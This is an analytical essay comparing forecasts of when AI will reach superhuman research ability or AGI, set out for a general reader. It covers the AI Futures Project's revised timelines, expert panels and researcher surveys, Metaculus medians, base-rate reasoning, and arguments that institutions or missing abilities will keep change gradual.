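
The group has moved its forecast dates later and then earlier again since April 2025. The table gives the forecasters' own medians, which they set after adjusting the model's output, except in the last row, which gives the range they published.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Coding milestone | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | | | 2028 |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2030 (superhuman coder) | | 2031 |
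| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | 2031 | End of 2030 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Mid-2032 | | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | | About mid-2029 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Mid-2030 | | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Slightly earlier than in April | End of 2028 | |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Slightly earlier than in April | About 2030 | |
| 10 November 2026 | All | | 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

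From December 2025 onwards, the coding milestone is the AC. The April 2026 forecast dates for TED-AI are inferred from the AI Futures Project's statement that both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier. In December, Kokotajlo gave his SAR median only as a year, which is probably why it appears to fall after his median for the more demanding TED-AI. The August forecasts, like the November ones, are conditional on no slowdown.

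The dates forecast in December 2025 were later mostly because the model had changed. With Lifland's median settings and superexponential growth, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI helps research before it can do all the coding. The old model had not accounted for software improvements getting harder to find, and it contained the bug that titotal had noticed. Another year came from new settings, mainly for how time horizons grow, and another from slower expected growth in chips and staff. The last came from recognising that experiments need computing power as well as researchers. Kokotajlo accepted the result somewhat against his intuition that the AC could not be more than five years away after so much progress in the previous five.

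By April 2026, new models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had stayed on the faster trend in time horizons that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or six months at his new doubling time. The AI Futures Project also cited sales of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which reached an annual rate of $2.5 billion nine months after release. It gave less weight to the fact that some researchers at AI companies were still repeating their early forecast dates.

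### What uplift and revenue added

Nobody knew what time horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the milestone.

Their favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is u today, the excess doubles every D months, and an AC corresponds to an uplift of U, then

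months until an AC = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, D = 5 months and U = 20. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That would put the AC in May 2028.

Today's uplift is the weakest of these numbers. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A study by METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With Kokotajlo's other estimates held fixed, starting from 4 brings the AC forward to September 2027, while starting from 1.04 delays it to the spring of 2030. The doubling time also relies partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so its excess over 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo settled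 on five months after allowing for an unusually strong model and for the opinions of researchers who thought growth was slower.

For their other new method, the forecasters related the leading AI company's annual revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points. They extended that relationship and guessed what a company's annual revenue would be when it reached the AC. This forecast can respond to a slowdown in chips or a speedup in research, unlike one that extrapolates revenue by date. But revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells to customers, and AI's ability doesn't directly affect either.

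All three methods gave similar dates for the AC, which made the forecasters more confident. Kokotajlo found the agreement striking because he had chosen the settings without working out what they implied. But it is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same few people chose all the settings, many of them by judgement. The AI Futures Project conceded that these people might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift settings.

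For the third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, the model produced a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%, partly because poor judgement and misaligned behaviour might hold AI back even as its technical skill kept growing. But he also saw a reason to expect an AC sooner, because in preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with answers that the testers could check.

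The forecasters also compared events with *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, which would bring the AC in mid-2027. But nothing in August suggested an emergency. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's site noticed that Kokotajlo had moved his most likely year from 2027 to 2028 and lowered his probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%.

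### November 2026

Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a SAR in 2027, mainly because METR had reported that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. METR attributed the speedup mostly to AI, and the forecasters inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, the probability of such a figure by November 2026 had been less than 4%. The figure also put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas most other measures had been running behind it.

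To make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, AI must speed up the staff's own work by considerably more than that, or help them choose much better experiments. Much of AI research consists of running experiments, and faster staff do not have more chips to run them on.

The forecasters then estimated when a SAR would arrive in several ways.

| Method | Date for the SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
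| Extend the speedup that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much extra uplift each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving its own software | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

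The straight-line forecast is the best argument for 2027, because it does not require progress to accelerate any further. If taste keeps improving at its recent rate, AI will probably catch up with the best human researchers before the end of that year. Several of the other forecasts also leave out any further acceleration from automation. On this reasoning, a sceptic who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion still has to explain why progress should slow from its present rate.

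The February date deserves less trust. The forecasters got it by discarding every simulation that was inconsistent with METR's estimate, which left only a small and unusual part of their model's results. In the typical remaining simulation, AI's research taste already matched the median human researcher's in September 2026. When they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later. They could not determine why their model had gone wrong, and they warned that they had written quickly and might have made errors.

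The methods also share much of their evidence. Most depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own staff, so an error in that one company's evidence would move several of the dates together. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3, and Mother Jones reported that similar research at OpenAI found only a small increase in the rate of progress. Ramez Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that, on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task AI could do grew far more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* had projected. Lifland's move from a median of about 2030 to 2027 in three months is reasonable if a speedup of about 1.7 is right, but if the true figure is nearer the bottom of METR's range, the August dates were more accurate.

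### Others who expect it soon

The other well-known short forecasts mostly concern different events. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board who was speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or somebody will overthrow the government. Mother Jones, which quoted the remark in November 2026, called such an early date an outlier. He was describing a danger too large to ignore, and we can't infer from his remark when he thinks a SAR is more likely than not.

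Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. That describes where the trend leads if nothing interferes with it, and Cotra has called for much more and much better evidence. However, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

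Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher is possible in 2027 but puts the chance somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed development. He also thinks many of the people who changed their minds in November were late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. In his opinion, METR's report should have caused only a small revision. His point about how forecasters respond to evidence is fair, but the companies had an interest in the answer, and METR at least sent its own researchers to look.

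The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a 60% chance of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast fits a superhuman AI researcher in 2028 as easily as one in 2027.

OpenAI has set a target instead of giving a probability. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had met its goal of creating an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies often miss their targets, but this one was at least set by people who can see the unreleased models.

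Anthropic went further and predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written before METR's report, predicted that events would clearly falsify that forecast by the middle of 2027. It expected more modest systems in early 2027, which would perhaps double the speed of research engineering and usually succeed at tasks that take a skilled engineer a full day. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, AI was already helping more than that by November 2026, since doubling engineering speed alone would multiply the overall pace by less than 1.7.

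## The case for the 2030s to mid-century

Expert panels and large surveys of AI researchers mostly give later dates than Kokotajlo and Lifland do. The typical participant thinks AI will probably surpass skilled professionals at nearly all desk work this century, but probably not this decade.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The most detailed evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has polled since the summer of 2025. Its experts are leading AI scientists, people from the AI industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute also questions superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) and members of the public. It sends out new questions roughly every month, and panelists explain their forecasts in writing.

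The eighth set ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. The human standard is performance in 2025, so it does not rise if workers improve by using AI. A footnote instead describes the milestone as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which leaves some doubt about how panelists understood it.

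The experts and superforecasters forecast whether, and in what year, more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, which is different from forecasting when it would exist. The median expert gave this an 80% chance, and the experts' median year, assuming it happens, was 2050. The superforecasters also gave it 80%, and their median year was 2047.

News reports tend to drop the assumption, although it makes the dates earlier. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives a rough overall forecast.

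| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

By this estimate, the overall chance of AGI doesn't pass 50% until the late 2050s. But the typical expert sees about a one-in-five chance of AGI within 13 years.

The range from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's own uncertainty, and the experts also disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation in the forecasts in the panel's first three sets of questions. It also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about.

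The institute's comparison with 2025 covers how important panelists expect AI to be by 2040, not when they expect AGI to arrive. Panelists used a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" by spring 2026.

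Two other answers suggest that the experts expect progress to slow down soon. When the survey opened, AI's time horizon on software tasks, at 80% success, was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling about every seven months. At that pace AI would reach eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027, but the experts' median forecast was 2030. Both answers can be right only if each doubling from 2027 onwards takes more than two years. The superforecasters' median of 2028 implies a much milder slowdown. The experts may have good reasons to expect the trend to break, or they may have answered the questions separately without checking that the answers were consistent.

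The panel has since answered further questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the ninth set, which covered catastrophes, cybercrime, democratic backsliding and government restrictions on AI models. The AGI dates the panel gave in the spring therefore appear to be its latest.

### AI researchers and Metaculus

The research group AI Impacts published the latest large survey of AI researchers in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

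These researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task (HLMI) by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. The gap between the two dates also appeared in earlier rounds and remains unexplained.

HLMI includes physical work, so it should be harder to reach than the LEAP milestone, yet the researchers expect it eight years sooner. Part of the reason may be that the LEAP question, unlike the HLMI one, allows for wars, bans and depressions. The respondents also differed. The comparison is a reason not to read much into the difference between 2042 and 2050.

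Researchers have been more sceptical that AI could do their own jobs. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the median respondent in the 2023 round of the survey gave a 5% chance that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2033. Kokotajlo and Lifland now expect AI to be able to do this in 2027.

Forecasters on Metaculus give earlier dates, though for easier milestones. In the second half of 2026, their median for the first "general AI system" was November 2030, with a 25% chance by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. About 1,900 people had made a forecast. To qualify, a system must pass a fixed set of tests, which include assembling a model car from instructions and holding a long conversation with judges who try to expose it as a machine. A system could pass all of these tests without being good at professional work such as law.

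Metaculus's median forecast for "weakly general" AI was September 2027. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes such an AI as one system that can do what a typical college graduate finds easy, including completing the mathematics section of the SAT from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Metaculus forecasters also expect superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI, which they date to September 2027. That gives January 2030 for superintelligence, ten months before their date for the supposedly less capable "general AI system". Adding medians is a rough method, and only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence. But the order makes some sense if forecasters think the robotics test, rather than a lack of intelligence, will delay the general system.

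### How far the dates have moved

All these dates are much earlier than they were around 2020.

| Forecast | Early median | Later median | Latest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, HLMI | About 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) | 2042 (December 2024) |
| AI researchers, every occupation | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) | 2098 (December 2024) |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2050 (early 2020) | January 2026 (about three years later) | September 2027 (second half of 2026) |
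| Metaculus, general AI | About 2070 (2020) | April 2030 (early 2025) | November 2030 (second half of 2026) |

Sarma and colleagues consider the shift a stronger signal because surveys, markets and compute-based models all moved in the same direction. But these sources are not fully independent, because forecasters read one another and everyone saw the same chatbots in 2022 and 2023, when the researchers' date for HLMI moved the most.

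Forecasts for general AI have moved both earlier and later. The Metaculus median was January 2032 in late 2024 and April 2030 in early 2025. By February 2026 it had moved back to April 2033, according to a copy of the question kept by Longterm Wiki, and it later returned to 2030. Individual forecasts followed a similar pattern. FutureSearch found that, of the people it tracked, only the writer Benjamin Todd moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. An earlier forecast date for weakly general AI, January 2026, passed without a qualifying system.

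### Why it could take decades

Many technological trends have stopped without much warning, though people at the time usually found it easy to explain why they would continue. Airliners got faster for half a century, up to the supersonic Concorde, but today's are slower than Concorde. Processor clock speeds rose several hundredfold between 1980 and the early 2000s and have not doubled since.

A more formal version of this argument starts from base rates, meaning how often things of a given kind have happened. If something has failed to happen in T years of trying, and we know nothing else about it, Laplace's rule of succession gives

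chance of it happening within the next n years = n / (T + n + 1)

Researchers have been trying to build general AI for about 70 years, since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The rule gives a 12% chance of success within 10 years, 25% by 2050 and 51% by 2100. The LEAP experts are more optimistic, so they evidently give weight to recent progress.

The calculation's weakness is that it treats 1965 and 2026 as equally good attempts. One could count computing power instead of years. If the effective compute used each year grows tenfold, next year's compute will be nine times all the compute used before it, and the same rule gives a 90% chance of AGI next year. But the rule would also have given 90% in every previous year of such growth, and been wrong each time. Base rates are a reason to avoid overconfidence in a trend, but we cannot use them to choose between 2030 and 2050 unless we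 already know what to count.

The difficulty of the milestone is a better argument for late dates. AI has to beat strong professionals in every occupation, so the date depends on the occupation that takes longest. Suppose there are 300 occupations, and by some year AI has a 99% chance of being good enough at each. If the chances are independent, the chance that it is good enough at all of them is 5%. The slowest occupations would probably be ones where answers are hard to check, and where feedback takes years or much of the knowledge is unwritten. AI could transform most of the economy without meeting the panel's definition.

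*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* takes this style of reasoning much further. It lists the steps needed for AI to do most human work for under $25 an hour by 2043, and gives each a probability, between 16% and 95%, assuming the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplied together, these probabilities come to 0.4%.

One reader of that essay objected that its steps tend to succeed or fail together. For example, cheap AI and an enormous expansion of chip production would probably have the same causes. Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, but people find it very hard to estimate probabilities this way. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each looks 60% likely on its own. Multiplying gives 0.6%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that AI research is easier than it looks, in which case each step is 90% likely, and a 70% chance that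 it is harder, in which case each is 47% likely. Every step still looks 60% likely on its own, but the chance that all ten succeed is over 10%. After nine successes, the tenth would be about 90% likely.

The same objection applies to the 300 occupations. One new model can improve at law, accounting and engineering at once, so the true figure is somewhere between 5% and 99%. An "every occupation" test justifies a later date than a test of research ability, but how much later depends on whether the last few occupations need different abilities or better versions of the same ones.

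### What the polls leave out

Many panelists have other jobs, and an economist or policy researcher may know a great deal about how technology spreads but rarely use the newest models. Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues the organisers sampled from. Including more of these researchers would probably have made the forecast dates earlier, though people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take a job building it.

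Superforecasters are skilled partly because they stick close to base rates, which works well for elections and wars but less well for something without precedent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they underestimated the past 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts did. But expecting AGI soon doesn't guarantee better short-term forecasts. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence after 2030 did about as well as those who expected it sooner.

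Forecast dates that keep moving in the same direction are also suspicious. A forecaster who expects next year's evidence to bring the date forward should bring it forward now. In the AI Impacts survey, the date for HLMI has moved earlier with every new round, by a total of 19 years over eight years. This may mean that researchers adjust too little each time. But there have been only four rounds, and most of the movement came in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

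The more serious problem is that the polls are out of date. The researchers answered almost two years ago, and the LEAP panelists answered six months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after this and other results.

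Some of the gap between the two camps would remain even if the panel updated its forecasts, because the AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, whereas the LEAP dates include that possibility. A deliberate slowdown may be becoming more likely, since more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

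A panelist could also accept METR's estimate, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2028, and still put AGI in the 2040s. AI research is unusually easy to automate because it happens on computers and many of its results are quick to check. But this panelist would have to explain why a company with thousands of superhuman researchers would need more than a decade to automate the remaining desk jobs.

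## The case that institutions or missing abilities will keep change gradual

A company with thousands of superhuman AI researchers might still need decades to change how everyone else works, because hospitals, courts and employers would have to adapt. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this argument as computer scientists at Princeton University, and they call AI a "normal technology". Other sceptics think present AI lacks some ability that larger models will not supply, so they doubt that superhuman AI researchers are close.

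People often make these two arguments together, but they have different implications. If AI mainly lacks an ability, change could come quickly once somebody supplies it, whereas a better model will not remove obstacles that are mainly institutional.

### From invention to adaptation

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) counts even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as normal. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as those technologies did, with people remaining in control. A new technology affects the economy through four stages. First, researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as coding agents. Next, people adopt the products and learn to use them well. Finally, organisations and laws adapt, which takes longest.

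Even software companies have barely started to adapt, according to AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on* (2026), the text of a July keynote by Narayanan. He guesses that cheap code will eventually let every team have its own tailored programs, and that many firms will write their own software instead of buying it. That would be an industry-wide change that no AI company could bring about by releasing a model.

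Narayanan's main precedent is the electrification of factories. Steam-powered factories had one huge engine that drove every machine through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric generator, but this did not work as well as they had hoped. The large gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the building around the assembly line. This also required new labour laws and new ways of training and hiring workers, and the whole process took 40 years. He thinks companies that treat an AI agent as a drop-in replacement for an employee are making the same mistake.

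Narayanan doubts that more capable AI will shorten the wait much, because it tends to speed up parts of a job that were not holding it back. He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something that the engineers understand well enough to take responsibility for. The coding was only about a third of the work, so if agents did all of it instantly and nothing else changed, a project would finish 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan expects people to keep the deciding and delivering, even if AI could learn to do both, because somebody has to be accountable for the result. That prediction depends on what customers and employers will accept, so it is less certain than the arithmetic.

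Outside software, the delays are often legal or physical. Testing a new drug can take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients, however quickly AI finds the molecule. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. In some fields, faster work may bring little benefit. For example, AI makes lawsuits easier to file, which creates more work for lawyers.

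Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about AI's effects, so they do not think the quality of the latest model counts for or against it. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people should not agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing, or disagree if a breakthrough came the next day. This position is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test. They also decline to describe 2035 or 2045, though they expect 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

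### Why they doubt superintelligence as a yardstick

Narayanan and Kapoor object to measuring AI against the best human, because human ability is not a fixed standard. Learning and tools set most of the limits on what people can do, so a modern person with a computer would seem superintelligent to someone from the ancient world, even though human biology has not improved. Because AI is another tool, Narayanan and Kapoor would rather compare AI working alone with people using AI. Progress in AI can improve both sides of that comparison.

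Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that people are already close to the best possible performance on many tasks. Nobody will predict the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. In chess, a computer can turn extra calculation into a decisive advantage, but they expect few real-world tasks to resemble chess. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected humans for accurate forecasting, so there was no reason to think they had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the limit depends on the available data rather than on human biology, and that a trained team with simple software can already extract nearly everything the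 data contain.

The prediction about persuasion now looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The prediction may still hold if read strictly, because giving to charity is not quite acting against one's own interests.

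Forecasts of rapid change could hold even if AI does not far surpass people at most tasks, because they depend on only a few abilities. An AI that forecast elections no better than a good team of people could still be far ahead of everyone at AI research or at breaking into computers. People using AI will outperform AI alone only while the people contribute something, and in chess they no longer do, because the best programs play better without human help.

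### What they now grant about fast progress

Narayanan and Kapoor's position on recursive self-improvement (RSI) has shifted. In September 2025 they thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to it, and that it would not produce superintelligence anyway because an AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved RSI.

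By July 2026, Narayanan was taking the companies' plans for RSI seriously and presenting the framework as correct unless a discontinuity such as RSI intervenes. But he treats RSI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate dimensions of progress, and denies that reaching one automatically leads to the next. At one extreme, a company could announce RSI when its model had only tried many small changes to its own design and kept the ones that worked, which older automated systems could also do. At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He expects near-term RSI to improve things that are easy to measure, such as speed and efficiency. He thinks even today's models could transform the economy, given a couple of decades of adaptation.

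Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (10 November 2026), expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly. They are founding a research organisation, STABL, partly to get early warning of recursive self-improvement (RSI). They place people on a chart according to how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. They put many AI chief executives in the same corner as some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both groups assume that superintelligence would overcome the obstacles. The opposite corner contains people who want to preserve institutions as they are, even where that means resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

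Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the technology and the obstacles seriously, and to reform the institutions. They ask, for instance, whether computer simulation could make drug testing faster. Such reforms are in slight tension with the forecast, because if they succeed, they will shorten the delays that make gradual change likely. Very capable AI might also help with the reforms.

### What employment data show

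The US labour market has stayed close to normal. In a May 2026 newsletter essay, Kapoor and Narayanan discussed the writer Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about safety but agrees about jobs. He noted that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, though hiring had stalled and payrolls had shrunk slightly, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026).

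Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. The bank also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Some of the layoffs may have had other causes. In every case that Narayanan and Kapoor examined, the company was under financial pressure and found AI convenient to blame.

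Call centres are a better place to look for an effect, because much of their work is conversation. Revelio Labs found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that call-centre jobs worldwide had fallen 5.3% from their peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries it studied, half the workers who left found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

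A fall of 5.3% in under three years is about 2% a year, and at that rate the industry would halve in about 35 years. It may still be growing in the Philippines, where the industry association says contact centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026).

Narayanan's best example is translation. By his account, AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, yet their employment has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is no limit to how much people might want translated. Radiologists have grown in number and use AI enthusiastically, even though the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted ten years ago that they would be practically extinct within five. When a service gets cheaper and faster, people often buy more of it. However, job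 counts don't show changes in pay or in the work itself, which can be large.

The amount of time people spend using AI is another measure of adoption. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, cite 2024 data showing that 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In 2025, nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distinguish access to a tool from use of it, but both figures predate the agents of 2026 and are weak evidence of how much people use AI today.

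The employment data are what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. They are also compatible with a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because someone who forecasts that would not necessarily expect mass unemployment in 2026. And they fit the view that AI is still too unreliable for most jobs. To separate these views, we would need to see how employers respond once AI can do an entire occupation cheaply and reliably. If they still kept most of their workers for ten years, institutions would be the likely reason. If they let most of them go within two, the earlier delay probably came from weaknesses in the AI.

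### What present methods might lack

Narayanan thinks weaknesses in the AI explain part of the delay. Reliability is the most common concern about using agents, and by his team's measures it rose only five or ten percentage points over roughly two years, while accuracy rose sharply. Small errors accumulate in long jobs, so an agent that performs each step correctly 99% of the time, and never notices its own mistakes, will complete a 100-step job correctly only about 37% of the time. He says an agent can currently be general-purpose, fully automated or suitable for high-stakes work, but not all three at once.

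*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that general intelligence originally meant the ability to cope flexibly with new situations, and that high scores on well-known tasks are not enough to show it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, grants in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026) that reliability may be improving, but doubts it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars companies are investing.

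Some of the older arguments no longer hold. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* describes an October 2025 keynote in which Marcus argued that adding data and computing power had begun to improve models less. But AI's abilities grew faster in 2026 than before.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to interpret. Marcus (2026) points out in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that an exceptional mathematician guided the AI for months, which would have been unnecessary if AGI had arrived. Alpöge gives Claude more of the credit in a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He recalls that he chose the direction and found the right setting for the problem, and that Claude then far outpaced him.

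Mathematics also has an advantage that most work lacks, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the new system could be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of proof-checking software, with no value in other fields. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

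Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, draws a more alarming conclusion from the same fact. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including making better AI. Marcus and Yudkowsky could both be right about mathematics and still disagree about how much of AI research consists of problems with testable answers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes two open-ended research projects that agents attempted. Reviewers rejected both of the resulting papers.

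Learning on the job is another candidate for the missing ability. A person who is stuck on a problem can sleep on it and return with a better way of thinking about it. Narayanan believes that current AI cannot improve its internal representation of a problem in this way while working on it, though he says this hypothesis needs testing. He found that research on continual learning mostly tries to stop models from forgetting old facts and skills. If the hypothesis is right, Kokotajlo's preferred substitute, a large store of files for each agent, may not be enough, because notes preserve an agent's conclusions without changing how it represents the problem.

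Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks AI mainly lacks an understanding of the physical world. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that AI learn largely by observation, as infants do, and build a "world model" to predict the results of its actions before it acts. He left Meta to found a company that works on such systems. In *The illusion of Generative AI, the insanity of massive bets on hyperscaling*, Marcus also calls for world models, along with neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

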